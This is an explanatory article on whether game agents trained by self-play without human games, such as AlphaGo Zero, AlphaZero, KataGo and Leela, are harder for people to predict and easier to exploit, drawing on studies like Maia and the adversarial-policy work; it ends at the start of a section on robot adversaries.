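# Whether training without human priors makes strong agents less predictable and more exploitable

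## What does it mean to train an agent without human priors?

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against copies of itself. DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that it presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and never saw a game between people. After 40 days of training, it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

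Those earlier versions had all learned partly from people. A human prior is anything taken from people that shapes how an agent (a program that chooses actions) behaves. Examples include recorded games, demonstrations, hand-written features of the board, and a training penalty for straying from what a person would do. A from-scratch agent starts from random play and learns without human games or demonstrations. A human-imitative agent learns to predict and copy what people do.

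Researchers had practical reasons for wanting to train agents without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, points out that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Learning from it may also limit how skilled an agent can become. But training without human data may create two problems, and an agent could have either one without the other. People may find it harder to predict an agent that never learned from people. An agent that has only played copies of itself may also have weaknesses that those copies never exploit. Researchers demonstrated such weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, by training otherwise weak programs to beat it.

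### Learning to copy people

Imitation starts from a large collection of recorded games. Each game breaks up into pairs, a position $s$ and the move $a$ that a person played there. The network takes in the position and puts out a probability for every legal move, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded move becomes more probable. If $p_\sigma(a|s)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\sigma$ gives to move $a$, each update goes in the direction

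$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

This amounts to reducing a penalty of $-\log p_\sigma(a|s)$. If the network gives the human move a probability of 0.2, the penalty for that position is 1.61; at 0.4 it falls to 0.92. After millions of positions, the network's output comes to resemble the distribution of moves that people choose in similar positions. The update doesn't depend on who won the game, so if most players blunder in a position, the network is trained to predict that blunder.

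The original AlphaGo began this way. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network, the part of a game program that proposes moves, on 30 million positions from the online Go server KGS. On positions held back from training, the network's first choice matched the person's move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result from another group on this measure, called move-matching accuracy, was 44.4%. Even a strong network would fall short of 100%, because two good players will often choose different moves in the same position.

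The second stage was self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. This is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

The team then trained a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. When trained on human games from KGS, the network memorised how particular games had ended, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Even the first AlphaGo thus relied only partly on human play, which shaped its choice of candidate moves, while its judgement of who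 was ahead came from its own games.

When that project's team combined its networks into a program that searched ahead, the network trained only to imitate people was a better source of candidate moves than the stronger network refined by self-play. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people pick out a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning focuses on the single best one. If they were right, the human data supplied a breadth that a program can lose as it gets stronger.

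### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero dropped the imitation stage. Two months later, DeepMind generalised the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the system. Most strong game programs trained from scratch since then, including KataGo, use some version of the same self-play loop.

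Training starts with one network that takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of move probabilities and $v$ estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights $\theta$ are random at first, so both outputs are noise.

To choose a move, the program runs a tree search guided by the network. For every move $a$ that it has considered in a position, it keeps the network's initial probability $P(a)$, the number of times it has tried the move so far $N(a)$, and the average evaluation of the positions that followed, $Q(a)$. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, at every step taking the move with the largest value of

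$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

The first term favours moves that have worked out well, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high prior probability but which have had few visits. Suppose two moves have the same $Q$. The first has a prior probability of 0.5 and nine visits, and the second has a prior probability of 0.1 and no visits. The second term is $0.15c$ for the first move and $0.3c$ for the second, so the next simulation tries the second move. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that evaluation in the average for each move on the path. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Researchers give a program's search budget in visits, the number of positions it examines before it moves.

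When the search ends, the visit counts are turned into a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Moves drawn from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ are usually much stronger than moves drawn from the raw $\mathbf{p}$, because the search has looked ahead. The program and its copy take turns playing moves chosen this way until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1.

Every position of the game now carries two lessons. The network should have proposed what the search ended up preferring, and it should have forecast the result that actually came about. Training therefore reduces

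$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value output to predict the game result, and the second trains the policy output to match the search. The third, scaled by a constant $c$, only keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

The middle term is the imitation penalty from before, except that a from-scratch agent imitates its own search instead of a person. The only outside information it receives is who won under the rules. To train a network on human games for comparison, the AlphaGo Zero team used the same formula but set $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to 1 for the move the person had played and reduced the weight of the value term to a hundredth.

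In that closed loop, a program that undervalues a tactic will rarely play it, so its games will contain few examples of the tactic working, and the next network will rate it even lower. The KataGo project's published notes on its methods describe this problem, with examples of correct moves that an older network had given a probability of 0.11% or even 0.008%. The standard remedy is to add noise to the search. In training, AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of the prior probability at the root of each search with random values, so that any legal move had some chance of being explored.

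AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero had promoted a new network only if it won 55% of games against the current best one, whereas AlphaZero continually updated a single network and played against its latest version. AlphaZero also stopped using the fact that Go positions are equivalent when rotated or reflected. With 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games, it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and it lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. DeepMind used the same training procedure for each game but trained a separate network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the chess network cannot play Go well.

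### What the human games were worth

Silver and colleagues trained two networks of identical design, one on human games from KGS and one by self-play, which let them examine what human data contributes. They tested both on professional games that neither had seen, and added a larger network from the final 40-day run to the comparison.

| Network | Training | First choice matches the professional's move | Error in predicting who won |
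|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but its lead was strikingly small. A network trained without human games agreed with professionals about half the time, and a bigger, longer-trained and much stronger version agreed slightly more often. A professional who guessed that AlphaGo Zero's network would choose the same move they did would therefore have been right in roughly half of these positions.

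The human-trained network learned from KGS games, mostly played by amateurs, and reached 60.4% accuracy on unseen KGS games, so a network trained on professional games might have shown a wider gap. The figures also measure the network without search, on positions from human games, and the program's own games may reach stranger positions.

The self-play network predicted game results better than the network trained on recorded games, even though the test games were between people. (Silver and colleagues write the opposite in their main text, but their error table shows a lower error for the self-play network.) Predicting people's moves and judging who is winning are evidently different skills, and training on recorded games helped more with the first.

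The self-play program overtook the human-trained one in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The 100–0 score overstates the case against human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. When the team compared designs on one fixed set of games, changing the type of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

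AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but the 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. The two programs differed in more than the human games, since Master also used rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to help evaluate a position. It is safe to conclude that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go and gave no lasting advantage. They may also have done harm, but this match is not enough evidence to tell.

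AlphaGo Zero's play was partly new and partly familiar. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the post announcing the program, describes unconventional strategies and creative new moves. The program also rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, though in some cases it came to prefer variations nobody had known. It learned most of the concepts that human teachers explain, but in an odd order. It understood ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. In a ladder, one side chases the other across the board, repeatedly threatening capture until the other runs out of room. In chess, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human openings by itself and played each of them frequently at some stage of its training. Good play seems to constrain a player a great deal, whether or not it learned from humans.

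### A matter of degree

AlphaGo Zero was not trained entirely "without human knowledge". Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge it was given: the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. Most people would regard these as facts about Go rather than opinions about how to play it. KataGo, the program at the centre of the exploitability debate, had much more knowledge built in.

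*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, a program designed to learn from self-play with less computation. It surpassed a leading replication of AlphaZero's Go program with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but its network receives more than the positions of the stones. One set of inputs marks stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, a concept that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn for itself. Others count a group's liberties (the empty points next to it, which it needs to survive) and mark areas that are provably safe however often their owner passes. A person decided that these things matter in Go and wrote the code that computes them.

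KataGo's network is also trained to predict auxiliary targets, mainly the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu reasoned that ownership targets would help show which parts of a position the network had misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not. To measure the effect of each component, he ran shorter training runs with one removed. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without the hand-made inputs and two small rules for finishing games, it needed 1.55 times as much. These runs lasted about two days, so they measure how fast the program learned but don't show whether it would eventually have played differently.

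The project has since added training targets such as the average evaluation over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. These come from the program's own search and add no human knowledge. Its developers have also started some training games from positions set up by hand, so that the program would practise situations it rarely reached on its own.

These forms of human help differ in how much they give KataGo. The ladder input provides a ready-made concept. A person chose ownership as a prediction target, but the rules of Go determine the correct value. A hand-written starting position determines which situation KataGo trains on but leaves it to work out what to play. KataGo doesn't learn from any of them what a person would do, which is what a human-imitative network learns. KataGo is therefore a from-scratch agent with some human priors. A successful attack on it beats an agent trained without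 human games, which is a narrower finding than beating one trained without any human help.

### Predictability

How predictable an agent is depends on who is trying to predict it and what they know about it, so calling an agent unpredictable means little without specifying both. A professional who has never watched AlphaGo Zero, a commentator who has studied hundreds of its games, and an engineer with a copy of its network would not predict its moves equally well. The engineer can run the copy and see the move, apart from any randomness in the search. An opponent can have this advantage too. The researchers who attacked KataGo, for example, could query its network on any position they liked.

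We can then measure predictability by showing the observer a set of positions, asking for the agent's next move in each, and counting the correct guesses. If the observer gives probabilities instead, we can score them with the penalty that imitation networks train on, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move the agent played. The observer can also be a program. For example, Maia, a chess network that imitates players of a chosen rating, can stand in for a human of that level.

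*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability in terms of outcomes such as performance and safety, since trying to forecast everything a system does often makes little sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a clear example from chess in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He cannot tell which move the former world champion Garry Kasparov will make. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, and he would guess the same move for a somewhat weaker grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect that Kasparov will win.

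Some of a strong agent's moves are surprising simply because the agent is strong, whatever it learned from. An observer who could always predict its moves could play as well as it does. This makes it hard to attribute surprising moves to missing human data, so a fair test has to compare agents of similar strength or control for strength in some other way.

### Exploitability

Exploitability has a standard definition for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value $v^*$, the average payoff when both sides play perfectly. A best response to an agent is the strategy that does best against that particular agent. Following Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, let $x$ be the agent's probabilities for its possible actions, $y$ the opponent's, and $A$ the table of payoffs to the agent. Then

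$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_y\, x^\top A\, y$$

which is how far the agent's payoff against its worst-case opponent falls below the value of the game. Perfect play scores zero.

Exploitability is easy to calculate by hand in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses with rock, ties with paper, and wins with scissors, for an average of −0.50 + 0.25 = −0.25. The average is 0 against constant rock and +0.25 against constant scissors. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. A player who chooses each move a third of the time averages 0 against every opponent and has an exploitability of 0.

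"Always paper" is itself a weak strategy. Anyone who notices it can play scissors and win every game, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the player it beats. A strategy can therefore exploit an opponent without being good at the game. The uniform player's average result against any opponent is predictable, even though an observer can guess its next move only one time in three.

The same game shows why self-play does not automatically reduce exploitability. A learner that trains only to beat its latest copy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is as exploitable as a strategy can be. This pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C yet C beats A, is called non-transitivity. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Cloud and colleagues cite a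 1951 proof that under this procedure, the exploitability of the players' average strategies falls to zero in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs. AlphaZero, which plays against its latest version, has no such guarantee.

Ordinary matches will not reveal how exploitable an agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used standard reinforcement learning to train an agent on Leduc, a toy version of poker. A nearly perfect opponent won 0.72 per game against it, but a best response would have won about 2.39, slightly more than it would win against a player who acts at random. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent can even score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their quirks while remaining highly exploitable itself.

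Nobody can compute an agent's exact exploitability in Go. Finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games, which is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em, with some $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$. Researchers can instead train an opponent against one fixed agent and see how much it wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) calls such an opponent an adversarial policy and its target the victim. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better attacker might still win.

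Exploitability also does a poor job of distinguishing between agents in games that end in a plain win or loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats either program every time, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly stronger. They suggest considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by measuring how much training the attacker needs. By that standard, a flaw is minor if finding it takes more computation than training the victim did, and serious if an attacker can find it quickly with little computation or a human amateur could memorise it.

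## Are self-play agents harder for people to predict?

Most of the evidence comes from chess. People have played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which records every move and the players' ratings. Researchers can take a position from one of these games and check whether a program picks the move the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested the leading chess programs this way and found that none predicted human moves well. It then introduced Maia, a network that imitates people.

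### How Maia was built

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns chess by self-play. Maia has a similar network but learns from human games. It comes in nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games from a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating is 1525, and 10% of players are above 2000, so the Maias cover a wide range of amateurs but not the strongest players.

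Maia predicts a person's move from the position and the last six moves by each side, choosing the move it rates most probable without any tree search. Including the recent moves raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Adding a search of only ten simulations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, although search is a large part of what makes AlphaZero strong. Search makes a program's moves less like a person's even if the program learned from human games, so training data is only one factor in how humanlike its play is.

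The team tested the programs on a month of games that Maia had not trained on, with 10,000 games for each rating band. They dropped the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

### How often programs and people choose the same move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia with eight versions of Leela, saved at different points in its training, and fifteen versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion. At the time, Stockfish combined a fast search with evaluation rules written by human experts, so it had human priors but did not imitate anyone. The team weakened it by limiting its depth, the number of moves ahead it can search. The table shows the rating band in which each of a selection of versions matched people most often. Leela's ratings are on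 its own internal scale and can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

| Program | Players it matched best | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
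| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Maia's lowest score in any band was 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equals the best score of any Leela or Stockfish version. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* gives figures of up to 53% for Maia, around 43% for Leela and around 38% for Stockfish. Its figures for Leela and Stockfish are lower than the peaks in the table because they describe typical performance.

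The programs also differ in which players they match. Each Maia matches players best near the rating it trained on and gets steadily worse further from it. Leela 2700 matches about 40% of moves whether the players are rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Every version of Stockfish matches strong players better than weak ones, even when it can search only one move ahead. A weakened Stockfish therefore doesn't play like a weak person. The University of Toronto CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, describes weakened Stockfish's play as ordinary Stockfish chess with a lot of noise.

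Many human blunders in chess are regular enough to predict. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for free, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. The group was surprised that Maia could capture a playing level at all, because weak players might have been making good moves interrupted by random blunders, which no model could predict.

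McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a different network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, a network could predict with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of those people had blundered. People who know which mistakes are common could therefore anticipate some of a human-imitative agent's errors as well as its good moves. Self-play training does not push an agent's errors towards the ones people make.

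### Later models of human play

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maias with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The separate networks' predictions were often inconsistent across levels. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, that slightly better players would blunder, and that players one level higher would find it again. In a test on 100,000 positions, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of positions for the original Maia, compared with 27% for Maia-2. The new network receives the same board features at every level, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that the rating changes how the network processes them.

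*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, a model that learned from the move sequences of human games and also predicts how long people will think and when they will resign. It adjusts how much it searches to match its opponent's level. Against people rated from 1000 to 2600 on Lichess, the average gap in skill was only 49 Elo points. Allie was competitive with grandmaster-level opponents rated around 2500, so an agent that learns only from people isn't necessarily weak.

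*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared the whole Maia series with other models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia, using whichever version was closest to the player's rating, matched 51.6% of players' moves, Maia-2 52.0%, GPT-3.5 (a general-purpose language model) 53.7%, Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. Part of Maia-3's gain came from seeing the previous seven positions, since people follow plans that show in their earlier moves. The same network design, trained on Leela's self-play games instead of human ones, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and went on to win several tournaments that included Stockfish.

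Go players have a similar tool. KataGo's developers offer a network called Human SL, which imitates players of a chosen rank. ("SL" stands for supervised learning, or training on recorded examples.)

People's choices vary too much for any model to get close to 100% on these tests. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about four equally likely moves.

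### Predicting people and predicting programs

Move-matching accuracy measures how well a program predicts people, but our question is how well people predict the program. The two are the same only for an observer who assumes the program will play the move they would play. A 1900-rated player who made that assumption about Leela 3200 would be right 46% of the time.

An agent can be more human-like than an engine and still be harder to predict. Suppose that in some position, half of all players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. An engine that always plays A agrees with a randomly chosen player 50% of the time, but an observer who knows that A is the most popular move, and guesses it, predicts the engine's move every time. An agent that imitates people perfectly would choose among the three moves with the same probabilities as people do. It would agree with a randomly chosen player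 only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time, and nobody could predict its move more than half the time.

Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, because Maia chooses the group's most probable move and leaves out individual players' odd mistakes. Maia can therefore stand in for an observer who knows what people usually play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often each pair of programs chose the same move on their test positions. Maia 1900 agreed with Leela 3200 on 63% of them, with Maia 1100 on 65%, and with Stockfish at depth 15 on 46%. Maia 1900 matched the moves of 1900-rated people 52.9% of the time.

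By this measure, Leela, a very strong agent trained from scratch, was easier to predict than actual people and about as easy as a program that imitates weaker players. Stockfish, which has hand-written human rules, was much harder to predict. So human priors alone do not make a program's moves easy to guess. Learning from people's choices seems to be what matters, though the imitation program was only slightly easier to predict than Leela.

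This result should be read with caution because, as in the AlphaGo Zero comparison, all the positions come from human games rather than the program's own. Maia and Leela also have similar networks, which might make them choose similar moves for reasons unrelated to people. Still, the result shows that Leela could be much more predictable than its 46% match rate suggests.

### Is strength the real cause?

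Leela differs from Maia in strength as well as in training. Weak players often blunder, and a strong engine won't match those moves however it was trained. Tang and colleagues' results, split by the player's rating, show how much this matters. For Leela and Stockfish, the table gives the best of the three versions they tested.

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Leela | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.7% | 40.5% | 36.9% |
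| 1600 to 2000 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 39.8% |
| Over 2000 | 53.9% | 48.7% | 44.6% |

Maia-2's lead over Leela at predicting human moves is about 11 points among the weakest players and about 5 among the strongest. Roughly half of the lead among the weakest players may therefore come from mistakes that Leela wouldn't make. The 5-point lead among the strongest is close to the result in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's networks trailed a human-trained network by 3 to 5 points at predicting professionals' moves.

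Strength is only part of the explanation, however. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maias predicted human moves better than the Leelas did at nearly every level of move quality, including good moves. Maia's lead was also about the same whether a position had one obvious move or several reasonable ones.

If strength were the main cause, weaker versions of Leela should match people better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found the opposite, although some chess commentators thought early versions of Leela played in an especially human way. Leela 1000 reached only 26.3% accuracy on the players it matched best, and accuracy rose as Leela got stronger. A from-scratch agent is weak early in training because it has only just stopped playing at random, so its mistakes don't resemble a beginner's. Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between their three versions, which averaged 44.5%,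 43.6% and 44.0% from weakest to strongest. The two studies disagree about the weaker Leelas, but neither found a version that matched people as well as Maia did. Leaving out human games makes an agent less human-like than an imitator of similar strength, though the difference looks modest among strong players.

AlphaGo's most famous move is a poor example of training without human data making an agent less predictable. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 broke rules Go players learn as children. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an account from people involved in the project, reports that onlookers were so shocked that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and suggests that its unconventional play probably came from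 learning through self-play with little or no reliance on human games. But this version of AlphaGo had started by imitating people, and that did not prevent the surprise. It played the move despite its own estimate because its search and self-play training favoured it.

Go programs have since become far stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. An opponent that strong will often surprise people, however it was trained.

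### Asking people to predict the moves

Few studies ask people to predict a program's next move. In one, *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), 86 people watched an agent play a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares and predicted which square it would take next. The paper also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people chose between four options. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time in the first experiment and 25% in the second, so success rates from different games are not directly comparable. To isolate the effect of human data, a study would have to show people two equally strong agents, one trained on human games and one by self-play.

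People are fairly good at predicting each other, even in games they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched others play unfamiliar games and predicted their moves. Their combined predictions assigned about as much probability to the moves people played as a computer model of quick, shallow reasoning did. If observers predict a player by imagining what they would do themselves after a little thought, they should predict an agent well if it chooses as people do and badly if it looks much further ahead, even when it learned from human games.

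The closest thing to a direct test of a self-play agent comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), who studied whether AlphaZero had chess ideas that people lacked and whether people could learn them, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the system's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

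To find ideas that people might not have, Schut and colleagues looked at positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the line of play that the program's search preferred with lines that it rated as worse. A neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Let $z_t^{+}$ be that list after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the list after $t$ moves of a worse one. The team looked for a direction $v$ such that

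$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-}$$

at every step. They favoured directions that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. Such a direction stands for something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan and doesn't increase as much otherwise. The team calls this a concept. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

The team filtered the candidate concepts for usefulness and then for novelty. To test usefulness, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they measured whether each remaining concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and dropped the 27.1% that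 were not.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters first got 13 of 52 puzzles right. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and got 24 of 51 right on a new set based on the same concepts. All four improved, but by different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

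In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Strong players know each part of this plan but would not normally combine the parts this way.

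The first-round score of 25% shows that AlphaZero can surprise the best players in the world. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the team had chosen positions where surprise was likely. The grandmasters were also looking for the best move rather than explicitly trying to guess AlphaZero's, though the two tasks are nearly the same for someone who trusts the program. The improvement is harder to interpret because everyone went through the same steps, with no comparison group, and simply learning to expect strange moves may have helped. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles.

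### How Go players changed

Professional Go players have had much more time with these programs. They traditionally relied on joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. According to *AI Finds A Way*, they now also study and play the new variations that AlphaGo Zero found.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) traced this change through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, comparing the opening corner sequences played before and after the first public release of a strong AI Go program in February 2017. A sequence that had almost never appeared in professional play became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of all corner sequences. The previously popular sequences quickly went out of use.

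Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of players without AI. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how engines changed elite chess, describes earlier research that had one, made up of Go players serving in the South Korean army without access to the new programs. These soldiers did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the improvement came from studying the programs rather than from a general trend.

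*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise after 2017. For most of that time, players had no computer to copy, so people and self-play programs were approaching the same moves independently, presumably because the moves are good. This helps explain why Leela matched people better as it got stronger.

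Familiarity with the programs' moves reduced the variety of corner sequences that professionals played. According to Choi and colleagues, the four most common sequences had made up 8–13% of the total for 15 years, and their share rose to as much as 37% after the programs arrived. The change was greatest among the best players. By 2021, ten sequences accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players learn more from the programs because the programs show which moves are good but not why. People with less skill or less time to study could find the same agent strange for much longer. These results concern superhuman Go programs in general, including some that learned partly from people, since February 2017 was eight months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero.

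Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard corner sequences, which are short enough to memorise, and more on the later stages, where games differ too much for them to prepare. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined those later stages in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when several fights on the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect them all.

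To calculate tension, they treated each group of stones and each contested area as a node in a network. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, first on the actual board and then after adding a stone at a random empty point. Two nodes got a strong link if their estimated ownership tended to shift together over many trials. The links form a matrix, and tension is its largest eigenvalue, which grows when many nodes are strongly linked to one another.

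Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than earlier ones, close to the level in games played by Leela Zero, a self-play Go program. But the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, around the time older Go programs were becoming stronger. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. In tournaments between different Go programs, moves tend to be further from the previous move and less often in contact with enemy stones, but professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on both counts.

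People also still handle complicated positions worse than the programs do. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced games, human errors increase steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates appear to stay low. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, planned around this difficulty when he played KataGo in July 2026. Before the deciding game, he said he would avoid fighting and take secure territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won that game by 11.5 points and the match by two games to one, which few people had expected. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage.

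The style of self-play programs therefore seems to become more familiar to experts who study them, at least in the parts of the game that experts can learn in advance. The programs' other moves remain hard to predict because the programs calculate further and more accurately than people can. An equally strong agent trained on human games would present the same difficulty.

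## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by playing excellent Go with a head start. A far worse player can also beat a strong program by finding a mistake it reliably makes and steering every game towards it. Researchers first trained such opponents against simulated robots, then used the same idea against KataGo.

### Robots that won by falling over

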